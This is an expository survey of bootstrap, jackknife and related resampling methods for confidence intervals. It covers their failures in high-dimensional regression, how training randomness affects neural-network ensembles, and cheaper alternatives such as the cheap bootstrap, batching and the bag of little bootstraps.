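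Dividing the jackknife variance by its known ratio, which means multiplying it by 1 − p/n, gives correct intervals for least squares with normal inputs. For the pairs bootstrap, El Karoui and Purdom replaced the count w with the weight 1 − α + αw. An α of 1 gives the ordinary bootstrap, and an α of 0 gives the original data every time. They chose α to make the variance correct, and error rates rose to between 5.1% and 6.1%, close to the intended 5%.

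The result is sensitive to α. At p/n = 0.5, the correct value is 0.92, and using 0.95 makes the variance about 30% too large. Finding the correct value also requires knowing how the inputs are distributed. To test this dependence, El Karoui and Purdom multiplied all the inputs of each observation by a random factor, so that some observations had much larger inputs than others. The inputs kept the same average variance and remained uncorrelated, but the pairs intervals at p/n = 0.5 were three to four times as wide as correct ones. The simple jackknife correction helped little.

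Liang and Ma (2026), in *Diffusion Bootstrap for High-Dimensional Linear Models*, calculated how strongly such factors affect the true variance. At p/n = 0.5, the variance of a coefficient is 2.0σ²/n with normal inputs but 9.5σ²/n if the factors follow an exponential distribution, so a correction designed for normal inputs cannot be right for both. An analyst who knew enough about the inputs to choose the correction would have little need for the bootstrap, since its main advantage is that it works without such knowledge.

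Resampling the rescaled leave-one-out errors is the method that depends least on the inputs, with an error rate of only about 7% when the inputs had random factors. The preprint calls it a possible general-purpose method but warns that universal ones may be hard to find. The journal version, El Karoui and Purdom's *Can We Trust the Bootstrap in High-dimensions?* (2018), is more optimistic. Its abstract describes the proposed methods as robust and able to adapt to the number of dimensions.

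### How much data restores accuracy

The older theory covers models whose number of coefficients grows more slowly than the number of observations, so these failures don't contradict it. Mammen (1993), in *Bootstrap and Wild Bootstrap for High Dimensional Linear Models*, showed that the pairs bootstrap is valid for weighted sums of coefficients, such as predictions, if p^(1+δ)/n approaches 0 for some positive δ as n grows. A model with p = n^0.9 meets this condition, but one with p = 0.3n does not. Bickel and Freedman had proved in 1983 that the residual bootstrap is valid under the stricter condition that p²/n approaches 0. Mammen also argued that different bootstraps converge at the same rate when p is fixed but at different rates when p grows.

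An analyst with 500 observations and 50 coefficients cannot tell from such a condition whether the interval is good enough. *Analysis of Bootstrap and Subsampling in High-dimensional Regularized Regression* (Clarté, Vandenbroucque and colleagues, 2024) gives more specific rates for ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. Once n/p is large, doubling it halves the relative error in the variance for the residual bootstrap and the jackknife, but quarters it for the pairs bootstrap. The first row of the table matches these rates, with a variance 10% too small for the residual bootstrap, 11% too large for the jackknife and only 3% too large for the pairs bootstrap.

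The pairs bootstrap is therefore a reasonable choice for ordinary least squares with at least ten observations per coefficient, but that ratio is not safe for every problem. At p/n = 0.1, El Karoui and Purdom's pairs bootstrap intervals were 16% too wide for inputs with exponential factors, and their error rate for absolute-error regression was only 1.3%.

### More parameters than observations

Ordinary least squares has no unique solution when the number of parameters, p, exceeds the number of observations, n, but ridge regression does, because its penalty selects one. Clarté and colleagues used ridge regression to study the resampling methods in this range. They derived exact results for large n and p with independent, normally distributed inputs, and simulations with 200 parameters agreed closely. They compared a penalty close to zero with the one that minimises prediction error.

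With the weak penalty and more observations than parameters, the pairs bootstrap overstated the variance and the residual bootstrap understated it, as El Karoui and Purdom had found. Clarté and colleagues reverse that earlier finding in their review of related work but describe it correctly in their results. With more parameters than observations, both methods understated the variance, so an analyst cannot rely on the pairs bootstrap to give a conservative estimate.

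The residual bootstrap fails here because the model can fit its training data almost perfectly, so the residuals it redraws are close to zero. Ridge regression suggests why the pairs bootstrap fails too. Its fitted coefficients are always a weighted sum of the training inputs, so with 100 observations and 200 parameters they lie in a 100-dimensional subspace. The coefficients from every resample lie in that same subspace. A new sample would have different inputs and therefore a different subspace, and no resample can reproduce this source of variation.

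The jackknife still overstated the variance, as expected from a general inequality of Efron and Stein, which guarantees that the jackknife variance is not too small on average. But jackknife intervals can miss the true value too often, because a penalised estimate is biased.

The best penalty greatly reduced the understatement, especially for the residual bootstrap, but did not remove it. When observations were scarce, resampling still gave a smaller variance than the Bayesian posterior, which is the correct measure of uncertainty if the true distribution of the coefficients is known. Logistic regression behaved similarly. With the weak penalty, the true variance and its estimates peaked for both models where p was close to n, where a model has just enough parameters to fit its training data perfectly.

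The penalty also introduces a bias that the bootstrap mostly misses. *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals* (2025) explains part of the problem using a single coefficient. If s is the average squared input and λ the penalty, ridge regression multiplies the true coefficient by s/(s + λ) on average. For s = λ = 1, it shrinks a true coefficient of 10 to 5. If half the resamples have s = 0.5 and the other half have s = 1.5, their average coefficients are 3.3 and 6, which average 4.7. Resampling shrinks the estimate further because a low s reduces the coefficient more than a high s raises it.

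The bootstrap estimates bias as the difference between the resamples' average and the original estimate. Here that difference is 0.3, while the true bias is 5. A percentile interval would be centred near 4.7, so even with the right width it could miss the true value of 10 almost every time. Clarté and colleagues found the same weakness in their model. As n/p grows, the true squared bias falls in proportion to (p/n)², but the pairs bootstrap's estimate of it falls in proportion to (p/n)⁴. They recommend the jackknife or subsampling for estimating bias.

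### Inputs with few effective dimensions

Independent inputs are an unfavourable case for the bootstrap because each one adds a new direction in which the model can fit noise. Real inputs often overlap. For example, 95 measurements of a flat might mostly reflect its size, age and location. Lopes (2014), in *A Residual Bootstrap for High-Dimensional Regression with Near Low-Rank Designs*, showed that the residual bootstrap can work for such data even when p is close to n.

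The method uses two ridge regressions. The first has a relatively strong penalty, which prevents it from fitting the noise, so its residuals resemble the true noise. The second has a weak penalty to keep the bias small. The analyst uses this second regression to compute the estimate and refits it to the resampled data. The proof requires the inputs' variance to fall off quickly from one direction to the next, which analysts can check. Many other methods for such problems instead assume that most coefficients are zero, which analysts usually cannot verify.

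Lopes tested 90% intervals for the average outcome at the training observation with the highest leverage. Bickel and Freedman had shown that the ordinary residual bootstrap fails for this quantity. With 100 observations, the ordinary bootstrap's intervals contained the true value 81% of the time when the model had 45 coefficients, but only 42% of the time when it had 95. The two-stage method's intervals contained it between 87% and 92% of the time.

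A simpler interval did about as well, with coverage between 87% and 91%. It used the same weakly penalised estimate, a normal distribution and the usual unbiased estimate of the noise variance. The improvement over the ordinary bootstrap therefore came from the penalty and a better estimate of the noise, and resampling added little. Lopes presents the work as a way to understand the bootstrap, not to outperform other methods.

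### Resampling from a learned distribution

Liang and Ma tried to avoid repeated observations. They trained a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic examples, on the inputs and outcomes of each data set. They drew 1,000 new data sets of 500 examples from it and refitted the regression to each. The ordinary pairs and residual bootstraps erred in opposite directions, as in the earlier simulations. With independent inputs, the new method's variance stayed close to the correct value for p/n from 0.1 to 0.5.

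Generating new examples is not enough. The pairs bootstrap still overestimated uncertainty when a little random noise was added to ordinary resamples. Training a diffusion model on the residuals alone did not help either, because least squares had already removed part of the noise. Liang and Ma also proved that a generator can come very close to the true distribution, by a standard measure of distance, and still give a hugely inflated variance. This can happen if the generator occasionally produces a data set with nearly redundant inputs, which can make the fitted coefficients enormous.

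Liang and Ma's main benchmark was easy for a diffusion model. All the true coefficients were 0, so the outcomes were unrelated to the inputs. Because the inputs and noise were also normal, the standardised data almost exactly followed the normal distribution from which the diffusion model starts, leaving it little to learn. They justify setting the coefficients to 0 by pointing out that the true error of least squares does not depend on them, but how well a diffusion model learns the data may depend on them. The method was less accurate when the inputs had random factors, particularly exponential ones, although it still improved on the pairs bootstrap for larger p/n. It also requires training a diffusion model in addition to the usual refits.

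### From linear models to networks

El Karoui and Purdom studied linear regression because its correct answer is known. They find the bootstrap's failures there troubling for more complicated models, where resampling may be the only tool and there is no exact result to check it against.

The variance ratios do not apply to neural networks. For a network with a billion parameters and a million training examples, the factor 1 − p/n would be −999, but a ratio of variances cannot be negative. The number of parameters is also a poor measure of how much noise a network fits.

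Some of the causes also apply to neural networks. If a network fits its training data perfectly, all its residuals are 0, so every data set from the residual bootstrap is identical to the original. A pairs resample omits about 37% of the examples, whatever the model. The results for ridge regression are also relevant to very wide networks, because these can resemble kernel regression, which is linear in a large set of fixed features.

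But those features are neither independent nor normally distributed. If they have few effective dimensions, as in Lopes's examples, the training data may cover most of the directions in which new inputs lie. The variation that resamples miss would then have little effect on predictions, even if it mattered for the parameters. Clarté and colleagues leave open how structure in the data, or a model of the wrong form, would change their results.

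Linear models also cannot show the effect of training randomness, because fitting them involves none. An ordinary bootstrap of a neural network mixes this randomness with variability from the data.

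## Resampling neural networks, whose training is itself random

The predictions of bootstrapped neural networks vary because of both random training and variation in the data. The resulting interval may have the wrong width, depending on whether the final prediction comes from one network or the average of several.

### Why identical data produce different networks

Sluijterman (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification of Machine Learning Models*, traces the randomness mainly to two steps. The computer sets the parameters to random values before training. During training, it divides the examples at random into small batches and adjusts the parameters after each batch. With 100 examples, batches of ten and three passes through the data, it makes 30 adjustments, each starting from where the last ended. The training loss has many low points, and different starting values or a different order of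 examples can lead to a different one.

Huang and colleagues give a formula for how the random initial weights affect very wide networks after training. They assume that every training step uses all the data, so the order of the data has no effect. An untrained network computes a random function s(x). Training adds a kernel regression fitted to the differences between the labels and s(x). Near the training examples, this correction cancels s(x) almost entirely, so networks with different initial weights nearly agree. Where examples are sparse, part of s(x) remains and the networks disagree.

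The simplest bootstrap trains one network on each resample, each with a new random start. In the example of flat prices, the standard deviation was 4,000 euros from data variability and 3,000 from training randomness. If resampling reproduces the data variability correctly, the results have a standard deviation of 5,000 euros. This spread is right for a single network but too wide for an average of several, and it doesn't show whether more data or more training runs would help. Using the same start for every resample doesn't separate the two sources cleanly, because a small change in the data can still lead training to a different low point.

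### What averaging removes

Suppose an analyst trains m networks on the same data from independent random starts and averages their predictions for one input. For a given data set, each prediction has mean A and some variance v, so the average has mean A and variance v/m. Over repeated data sets, the total variance is the variance of that mean plus the average of that variance:

Var(average of m networks) = Var(A) + E[v]/m

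The first term is data variability and the second is training randomness divided by m. Huang and colleagues prove this without assuming the two are independent, so v may differ between data sets.

Averaging five networks in the flat-price example reduces the standard deviation from 5,000 to 4,220 euros, and averaging 100 reduces it to 4,010. Averaging more networks cannot bring it below 4,000, because they all learn from the same 500 sales.

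An analyst cannot see this limit from the disagreement between the networks. Treating the 100 predictions as independent measurements would give a standard error of 3,000/√100 = 300 euros and a 95% interval of plus or minus 590 euros. The correct interval is plus or minus 7,860 euros, and the narrower interval would contain the true value only about 12% of the time.

### Separating the two sources with a grid

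To measure both sources, the analyst can draw R resamples and train S networks from different starts on each. The variance between networks that share a resample, averaged over the resamples, estimates training randomness. Call it W. The variance between the R resample averages, B, still contains some training randomness, because each average covers only S networks. By the formula above, B estimates data variability plus W/S, so

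data variability = B − W/S

For example, with S = 4 starts per resample, a variance of 4 between starts and a variance of B = 3 between resample averages, data variability is 3 − 4/4 = 2. The total variance is then 2 + 4 = 6 for a single network, 2 + 4/20 = 2.2 for an average of 20 networks, and 2 + 4/4 = 3 for an average of four. The last figure equals B, so an analyst whose final ensemble has S networks can use B directly.

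The grid requires R × S training runs. With 10 resamples and 4 starts, or 40 runs, the estimate of 2 has a standard uncertainty of about 1.4 if the results are normal, and the estimate could easily be negative. With 50 resamples, or 200 runs, the standard uncertainty is still 0.6. Huang and colleagues consider this multiplication of training runs a major obstacle and propose using one extra network to remove the training randomness. Any error in the bootstrap estimate of data variability also affects the grid, since both use the same resamples.

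### From early bootstraps to deep ensembles

Researchers began bootstrapping neural networks when they were small enough to retrain many times. Paass (1992), in *Assessing and Improving Neural Network Predictions by the Bootstrap Algorithm*, tried the method in a small simulation. Tibshirani (1996), in *A Comparison of Some Error Estimates for Neural Network Models*, compared it with the delta method and with the "sandwich" estimator, a classical formula that allows for a misspecified model. The bootstrap did best, partly because it captured the variability due to starting weights. The two formulas miss this variability because they are approximations around one trained network and don't account for the others that training could have produced.

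Heskes (1996), in *Practical Confidence and Prediction Intervals*, also took confidence intervals from networks trained on resamples. Heskes estimated the outcome noise from errors on held-out examples instead of the training residuals, which understate it. In a synthetic example, the intervals for future outcomes had coverage closer to the intended level than those of existing methods. Franke and Neumann, in *Bootstrapping Neural Networks*, proved that the bootstrap can consistently estimate the distribution of a network's fitted parameters.

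In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell train every network on the full data instead of on resamples, and vary only the initial weights and the order of the examples. They average the networks' predictions to get the final one. In regression, each network also predicts the variance of the outcome noise. To get the variance for a future outcome's interval, the method adds the average of these noise variances to the variance between the networks' predictions.

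The researchers used the full data for accuracy, since a resample omits more than a third of the examples and deep networks usually predict better with more data. They also cite an independent finding that random starts on the full data worked better than resampling. According to Huang and colleagues, ensembles in practice often have as few as five networks.

### Why resampling did not improve deep ensembles

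Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020), in *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, tested whether the examples missing from each resample explain the bootstrap's weak performance. Even after they adjusted for the number of distinct examples, ensembles trained on resamples did no better than simpler ones. They therefore questioned the role of data randomization as a source of uncertainty in deep learning.

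The missing examples do reduce accuracy. In *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022) found that networks trained on resamples often had prediction errors about 20% larger than ordinary deep ensembles. But Nixon and colleagues' result shows that this loss is not the whole explanation.

Another part of the explanation, based on the variance formula, may be that resampling adds variation to each network without adding information, and averaging a few networks removes only some of that variation. In the flat-price example, an average of five networks trained on the full data has a standard deviation of 4,220 euros. If each network gets its own resample, the variance is 4,000² + (4,000² + 3,000²)/5, so the standard deviation rises to 4,580 euros. Networks trained on the same data already differ, so they benefit less from resampling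 than decision trees, which come out the same every time unless some randomness is added.

An ensemble can therefore score worse with resampling and still have a more realistic spread. In the same example, networks trained on separate resamples have a spread of about 5,000 euros, and their average varies by a similar amount, 4,580 euros. Networks trained on the full data have a spread of only about 3,000 euros, although their average varies by 4,220 euros.

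### What the spread of an ensemble measures

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, give the best evidence that leaving out data variability does little harm. They trained grids of networks on four classification tasks, giving each example a random positive weight, as in the Bayesian bootstrap, rather than omitting some examples. They measured uncertainty by mutual information, which is how much learning the model's true parameters would be expected to reduce uncertainty about the label. With ample data, this is roughly proportional to the variance of the predicted probability.

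Training randomness was larger than data variability in all four tasks. The reported data variability probably still includes some training randomness, because Jain and Bates averaged over only 10 starts, or 4 for ImageNet. Subtracting this remaining randomness, as in the grid formula, would make the data variability even smaller. The last column gives rough values after this correction.

| Task | Training examples | Data part divided by training part, reported | Corrected |
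|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photos) | 50,000 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| ImageNet (photos) | 1.28 million | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| AG News (news topics) | 120,000 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 900 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

An ordinary deep ensemble recovered most of the training part, with estimates 83% to 94% as large and nearly the same ranking of the test examples. With the corrected ratios, a 95% interval for a single network would have 90% to 94% coverage if it left out data variability, assuming normal errors and no bias. Jain and Bates suggest that engineers who want more certain predictions may gain more from a larger ensemble than from more data.

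However, they use the bootstrap itself as the benchmark. They prove that it gives the right mutual information for large samples if the model can represent the truth and its parameters are identifiable, but acknowledge that both conditions are doubtful for deep networks. In ridge regression with more parameters than observations, resampling understated data variability. If the same happens in these networks, the ratios in the table are too low.

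The opposing evidence comes from simulations, where researchers can draw new data instead of resampling. Sluijterman and colleagues used a protein-structure data set to build an artificial data source with a known true function. They trained 50 networks on the same outcomes and another 50 each on newly simulated outcomes, then compared the variances of the predictions. With fewer than 5,000 training examples, data variability contributed more variance than training randomness did. As the number of training examples n grew, the contribution from data variability fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, more slowly than the 1/n that classical theory predicts. On four smaller benchmarks, this contribution was between 0.6 and 1.0 times that of training randomness. These comparisons kept the inputs fixed, so they leave out variation from sampling different inputs.

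Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, trained networks from 10 starts on each of 20 data sets drawn from a known curve. A deep ensemble of 10 networks captured only the training randomness, so it understated the total variance. Ensembles trained on resamples also understated it. Jiménez and colleagues attribute this to the limited range of examples in any one data set and to the fact that the bootstrap is only approximate in finite samples. They recommend treating such estimates as lower bounds.

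Both sides agree that the spread of a deep ensemble measures training randomness. They disagree about how much uncertainty the spread leaves out, and the tasks they studied tend to support different answers. Jain and Bates studied image and text classifiers, mostly with large data sets, while Sluijterman and colleagues studied small networks on noisy numerical data. The amount of data cannot be the only reason, since training randomness was also larger in the skin-lesion task, which had only 900 examples.

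The spread is also a poor guide to the error of the ensemble's average. The variance of that average is the data variability plus 1/m of the training randomness, while the spread estimates only the training randomness, undivided. With ten networks, an interval based on the spread is about 2.2 times too wide if data variability is 0.11 times the training randomness. If data variability is twice the training randomness, the interval is about 31% too narrow and its coverage is 82%. The width is right only when the two sources are nearly equal.

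### Adding data variability without a full grid

Sluijterman and colleagues designed bootstrapped deep ensembles to measure both parts at a lower cost. Sluijterman's 2025 thesis devotes a chapter to the method, which has four steps:

1. Train M networks on the full data and save a copy of each after 70% of its training.
2. For every training input, simulate a new outcome from each network's predicted average and noise.
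3. Repeat the last 30% of each network's training from the saved copy, using the new outcomes.
4. Average the squared differences between the original and retrained predictions to estimate data variability.

Because the restart is late, the retrained network likely stays near the same low point, so the difference should reflect the new outcomes rather than a new start. The variance between the original networks measures the training randomness, and the method divides this variance by M before adding the two parts. The prediction is the same as the ordinary ensemble's, so accuracy does not suffer. Training takes 30% more computation, and each prediction requires running twice as many networks.

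The researchers tested 80% confidence intervals on 100 simulated data sets from each of eight artificial sources modelled on standard benchmarks. They measured coverage separately at every test input, because an average can hide intervals that are too wide in one place and too narrow in another. On data about the strength of concrete, coverage typically missed the 80% target by 16 percentage points for their method, 29 for deep ensembles and 57 for the simple bootstrap. Their method beat deep ensembles on seven of the eight sources.

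The figures for the simple bootstrap need caution. On data from a simulated robot arm, its coverage was close to 0% at most inputs, even though its intervals were about 70% as wide as those of the new method, which had nearly the right coverage. Its narrower intervals and 20% larger prediction error would suggest coverage of around 50%, so something else must have gone wrong, but the cause is not clear from the reported results.

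The estimate of data variability also has limits. The two estimated parts added up to within 5% of the true total variance on three sources, but their sum was 22% too high for the robot arm. Both kinds of ensemble had low coverage at some inputs where all the networks made the same large error. Neither retraining nor comparing starts can detect an error that every network shares.

*Deep Bootstrap* (Chang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) also keeps all the original inputs and generates new outcomes. It uses a diffusion model that learns the whole distribution of outcomes at each input, so the noise need not be normal. The paper proves that the learned distribution approaches the true one as the data grow. Valid confidence intervals also require the bootstrap to reproduce the estimate's random error at the right scale.

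### Networks with a single solution

Another way to avoid training randomness is to use a model whose training always reaches the same result. Du, Barut and Jin (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification in CNN Through the Bootstrap of Convex Neural Networks*, use a version of a two-layer image network with a convex training loss, so training cannot get stuck at a suboptimal solution. Training on each resample can therefore start from the previous resample's solution, which cuts the number of training steps by about a factor of ten. With an ordinary network, starting this way would let examples from earlier resamples influence later results.

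Du and colleagues prove that the bootstrap reproduces how a smoothed version of the model varies around its own limit. That limit may be biased, so to show that the intervals are also valid for the true function, they assume that a two-layer network with linear activations can classify the data perfectly. Such a network only computes weighted sums of its inputs, so this second result covers a much simpler model than the networks people use.

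For harder images, Du and colleagues feed the convex model features from a pretrained deep network. That network stays fixed across the resamples, so the interval leaves out the uncertainty from its training. On pictures of clothes, the 95% intervals averaged 0.072 in length, compared with 0.105 for a bootstrap of ordinary networks and 0.116 for an ensemble of 20. Du and colleagues count shorter intervals as better, but they did not measure coverage, so theirs could be too narrow. In one demonstration, they allowed only five training iterations per resample. If that is too few to reach the solution, successive results depend on each other and the argument for the shortcut fails.

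### Recent tests of coverage

*Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) tested networks that stand in for slow crash simulations and found that shared error was the main problem. It trained ten networks to predict how a bumper beam deforms and compared their predictions with five new simulations. The ensemble's average error was 2.9%, but its 95% bands contained an average of 42% of the correct values, with a range of 5% to 67%. In the worst case, the networks agreed closely with each other but made the same error.

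The three runs with the highest coverage in that test achieved it partly because one badly trained network disagreed with the others, which widened the bands to 10 or 11 mm. The researchers kept that network because they considered occasional poor training part of what an ensemble should capture. But a band that depends on one badly trained network out of ten would change considerably if someone retrained the ensemble.

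Jiménez and colleagues show that an error shared by the networks can also distort the estimate of outcome noise. Part of their curve oscillates rapidly and has almost no noise. The networks smoothed over the oscillations in the same way, so the ensemble's spread stayed small, and the predicted noise variance rose to account for the resulting errors. A user would conclude that the outcomes there are unpredictable, although a better model could predict them almost exactly.

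Ensembles can still improve on single networks. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) studied networks trained on simulated examples to infer which parameter values could have produced an observation. Ensembles of five consistently had higher coverage than the average single network, and adding more networks helped further. But some ensembles remained overconfident, and even many simulations did not guarantee adequate coverage.

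Benevedes and Thaler (2025), in *Frequentist Uncertainties on Neural Density Ratios with wifi Ensembles*, estimate uncertainty without using the spread. Their task is to estimate the ratio between two probability distributions, which is common in particle physics. After training several networks, they treat them as fixed functions and model the logarithm of the ratio as a weighted sum of their outputs. The only remaining parameters are the weights, one for each network, so the classical formulas apply. Fitting the weights on data not used to train the networks justifies treating the networks as fixed.

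Benevedes and Thaler recommend training the networks on resamples, but only to make them differ. The width of the interval comes from the uncertainty in the weights used to combine the networks, so the method needs one ensemble instead of a new one for every resample. It assumes that some set of weights reproduces the true ratio exactly, which is more plausible with more networks. In their tests, on an artificial example with a known ratio and on simulated particle collisions, the intervals had the intended coverage.

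## Valid intervals from a handful of retrained models

Separating data variability from training randomness with a grid of resamples and random starts can take 200 training runs. Lam (2022), in *A Cheap Bootstrap Method for Fast Inference*, showed that two fits, one on the original data and one on a resample, can be enough for a valid confidence interval, though a wider one. The basic method assumes that fitting is not random, so neural networks need a correction.

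### The cheap bootstrap

The procedure has four steps:

1. Fit the model to the original data and record the result, such as the predicted price of a flat.
2. Draw R resamples, refit the model to each and record the new results.
3. Square the difference between each new result and the original one, average the R squares and take the square root. Call this number D.
4. Report the original result plus or minus t × D, where t is the 97.5th percentile of Student's t distribution with R degrees of freedom.

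Suppose a model predicts 310,000 euros for a flat, and three refits predict 313,000, 305,000 and 311,000. The differences from the original prediction are 3,000, −5,000 and 1,000, so D is 3,416. For three resamples t is 3.18, so the interval is plus or minus 10,900 euros. With only the first refit, D would be 3,000 and t would be 12.7, so the interval would be plus or minus 38,100 euros.

Unlike an ordinary standard deviation, D measures the refits' distances from the original result instead of from their average, and it divides by R instead of R − 1. One resample is therefore enough, because a single refit has a distance from the original result even though it has no spread around its own average.

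Comparing two errors shows why coverage can be right even then. The first is the unknown difference between the original result and the truth, and the second is the known difference between the refit and the original result. In large samples, both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and the same standard deviation, σ. The second error has this distribution whatever data the analyst collected, so it is independent of the first. Dividing the first error by the second cancels σ and leaves the ratio of two independent standard normal variables. This ratio lies between −12.7 and 12.7 in 95% of cases, so the original result differs from the truth by at most 12.7 times the observed difference in those cases. With R resamples, the ratio of the first error to D follows the t distribution with R degrees of freedom.

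The argument holds only if the estimate's error is roughly normal, centred on zero and proportional to 1/√n, and the resamples reproduce that distribution. The method therefore fails for a sample maximum, as the ordinary bootstrap does, and it cannot correct the bias of a heavily penalised model. Any error in the bootstrap's variance also affects the method. For example, the pairs bootstrap overstates the variance in linear regression with many coefficients. *Bootstrap in High Dimension with Low Computation* (2022) extends the guarantee to problems whose dimension grows almost as fast as the sample size, again with very few resamples.

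### What each extra training run buys

The table compares the width of the cheap bootstrap interval with that of an interval based on a known standard error. The figures come from Lam's large-sample formulas.

| Resamples R | Model fits | Multiplier t | Average relative width | Standard deviation of relative width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12.71 | 5.17 | 3.91 |
| 2 | 3 | 4.30 | 1.95 | 1.02 |
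| 3 | 4 | 3.18 | 1.50 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 5 | 2.78 | 1.33 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 6 | 2.57 | 1.25 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 11 | 2.23 | 1.11 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 21 | 2.09 | 1.05 | 0.17 |

Suppose each fit costs 1,000 euros and data variability has a standard deviation of 4,000 euros, as in the earlier flat-price example. Two fits, the original and one resample, cost 2,000 euros and give an average interval of plus or minus 40,600 euros. A third fit reduces this to 15,200. Six fits give 9,800 and eleven give 8,700, but no number of fits can reduce the average below 7,800. The second resample is therefore excellent value, while any after the tenth is poor value. Collecting more data also narrows the interval, but the analyst would need 56% more observations to offset the 25% of extra width at R = 5.

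The last column matters too, because the 95% guarantee is an average over resamples. With R = 1, the refit lands so close to the original result in about one case in eight that the interval is narrower than the one based on a known standard error. Its chance of containing the truth is then below 95%. Much wider intervals in other cases make up for this, but an analyst who can compute only one interval has good reason to use more than one resample.

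Ordinary bootstrap intervals lose coverage when they use only a few resamples. With two resamples, a percentile interval can only run from one refitted estimate to the other. In large samples, the true value is equally likely to fall below, between or above the two estimates, so coverage is one third. With R resamples, the range from the lowest to the highest estimate has coverage of (R − 1)/(R + 1), which reaches 95% only at R = 39.

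Lam's simulations are consistent with this. In 1,000 data sets of 100 observations from an exponential distribution, 95% percentile intervals for the population's 60th percentile contained the true value 32% of the time with two resamples, 69% with five and 80% with ten. The cheap bootstrap's coverage was 92% or 93% with any number of resamples from one to ten. Its coverage was also close to 95% in most of Lam's other examples, but fell to 91% for the correlation between two strongly skewed variables, with 1,000 observations and five or ten resamples. The cheap bootstrap's interval is always symmetric, so it cannot reflect the skew of a lopsided distribution.

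The coverage error of the two-sided interval shrinks in proportion to 1/n, as with the ordinary percentile interval. In *Studentized Cheap Bootstrap*, He, Lam and Yan (2026) reduce the error to order 1/n² by replacing the t multiplier with one estimated by resampling. Each outer resample then needs its own D, computed from about five inner resamples. With 1,000 outer resamples, this takes about 6,000 fits, compared with 51,000 for a studentised bootstrap with 50 inner resamples. This saves a lot of time when a model takes a second to fit, but 6,000 fits are still far too many for a large network.

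### When training itself is random

For a neural network, the two errors in the cheap bootstrap argument are no longer independent. If an unusual random start makes the original prediction too high, that prediction is far from both the truth and every refit's prediction. Lam gives two corrections for this shared error.

One method still measures distances from the original result but uses a larger multiplier, found by simulating normal variables for the worst possible mix of data variability and training randomness. The other measures the spread of the refits around their own average, divides by R − 1 and uses the t distribution with R − 1 degrees of freedom, so it needs at least two resamples. Its coverage is exact in large samples if the original and every refit average the same number of random runs.

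Lam tested both corrections on a simulated queue, where each estimate of the average waiting time came from 50 random runs. With ten or fewer resamples, coverage was 95% to 96% for the first and 93% to 94% for the second. Percentile intervals from the same resamples had coverage of 27% to 67%.

Lam also applied the method to ensembles of five networks trained on 200 artificial examples, and to data on Boston house prices. Interval widths levelled off after three or four resamples, which required training 20 to 25 networks. The results cover only widths, so they do not show whether the intervals contained the truth. The proof also assumes that the number of training runs behind each estimate grows with the amount of data, which makes their average nearly normal. An average of five networks may not be close enough to normal for the proof to apply.

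### Batching

Batching avoids resampling. The analyst splits the data into K equal parts, trains a model on each, and treats the K predictions as independent measurements. The interval is their average plus or minus t × s/√K, where s is their standard deviation and t has K − 1 degrees of freedom. In large samples, K batches give the same average interval width as a cheap bootstrap with K − 1 resamples, so five batches correspond to the row for R = 4.

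The advantage is shorter training time. If training time is proportional to the amount of data, training five models on a fifth of the data each takes no longer than training one model on all of it. A cheap bootstrap with the same average interval width takes five training runs on the full data.

The weak point is bias, because a model trained on a fifth of the data usually has a larger systematic error than one trained on all of it, and averaging five such models does not remove this error. Suppose the bias is proportional to 1/n and equals 0.1 standard errors for the full data. Using four batches raises it to 0.4 standard errors, which lowers coverage only to about 94%, but using 20 raises it to 2 standard errors, and coverage falls to roughly half.

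He and Lam (2021), in *Higher-Order Coverage Errors of Batching Methods via Edgeworth Expansions on t-Statistics*, compared this method with three variants. Two of them centre the interval on a model trained on all the data, which costs one extra full-size run but removes most of the bias from the centre. The third, the sectioned jackknife, leaves out one batch at a time. If T is the result from all the data and Tᵢ the result without batch i, it averages the K values

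K × T − (K − 1) × Tᵢ

A bias proportional to 1/n cancels exactly in this difference, but every run now uses most of the data, so the saving in computation disappears.

He and Lam proved that if the batch size stays fixed and the number of batches grows, the coverage of plain batching falls to 0, while that of the sectioned jackknife approaches the intended level. No variant was best for every problem. For a fixed amount of data, coverage errors tended to grow with the number of batches, though not always steadily, so a few large batches are a sensible choice. The width table also shows that using more than about ten batches would gain little.

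### The bag of little bootstraps

Another approach keeps many refits but makes each of them small. Kleiner, Talwalkar and colleagues (2011), in *A Scalable Bootstrap for Massive Data*, designed the bag of little bootstraps for data sets too large for one computer. It works as follows:

1. Draw a small subset of b observations without replacement.
2. Draw n observations with replacement from this subset, where n is the size of the full data set. Store only how often each of the b observations occurs.
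3. Fit the model with these counts as weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 100 times and calculate a standard error or the ends of an interval.
5. Repeat the whole procedure for several subsets and average the answers.

Unlike ordinary subsampling, the method needs no scaling, because every resample already has the nominal size n.

Kleiner and colleagues consider a million observations of 1 megabyte each, which take up 1 terabyte. An ordinary resample contains about 632 gigabytes of distinct data, while a subset of n^0.6 observations, or 3,981, takes up 4 gigabytes. Ten subsets with 100 resamples each require 1,000 fits. Summed over all fits, these process about 4 million distinct observations, compared with 63 million for an ordinary bootstrap with 100 resamples.

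Kleiner and colleagues simulated linear regressions with 20,000 observations and 100 coefficients. The method reached accurate interval widths sooner than the ordinary bootstrap for every subset size they tried, using one or two subsets when these were large and 10 to 14 when they were small. Logistic regression was harder, and in the most difficult case subsets of about 380 observations or fewer left a larger error than the ordinary bootstrap, although this gap closed as the dataset grew. They compared widths instead of coverage because measuring coverage would have taken too many runs.

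The method is no more robust to outliers than the model it refits. *Robust, scalable and fast bootstrap method for analyzing large scale data* (2015) showed that one outlier can ruin the method's results when the model is fit by least squares.

Large neural networks pose a more basic problem. In the example with a million observations, each member of a subset appears about 251 times in every resample, so resamples almost never omit a member and differ only in how much weight each one gets. A very wide network that fits all its labels exactly ends up with the same function regardless of these weights. The refits would then differ only through training randomness, and the interval would miss data variability entirely.

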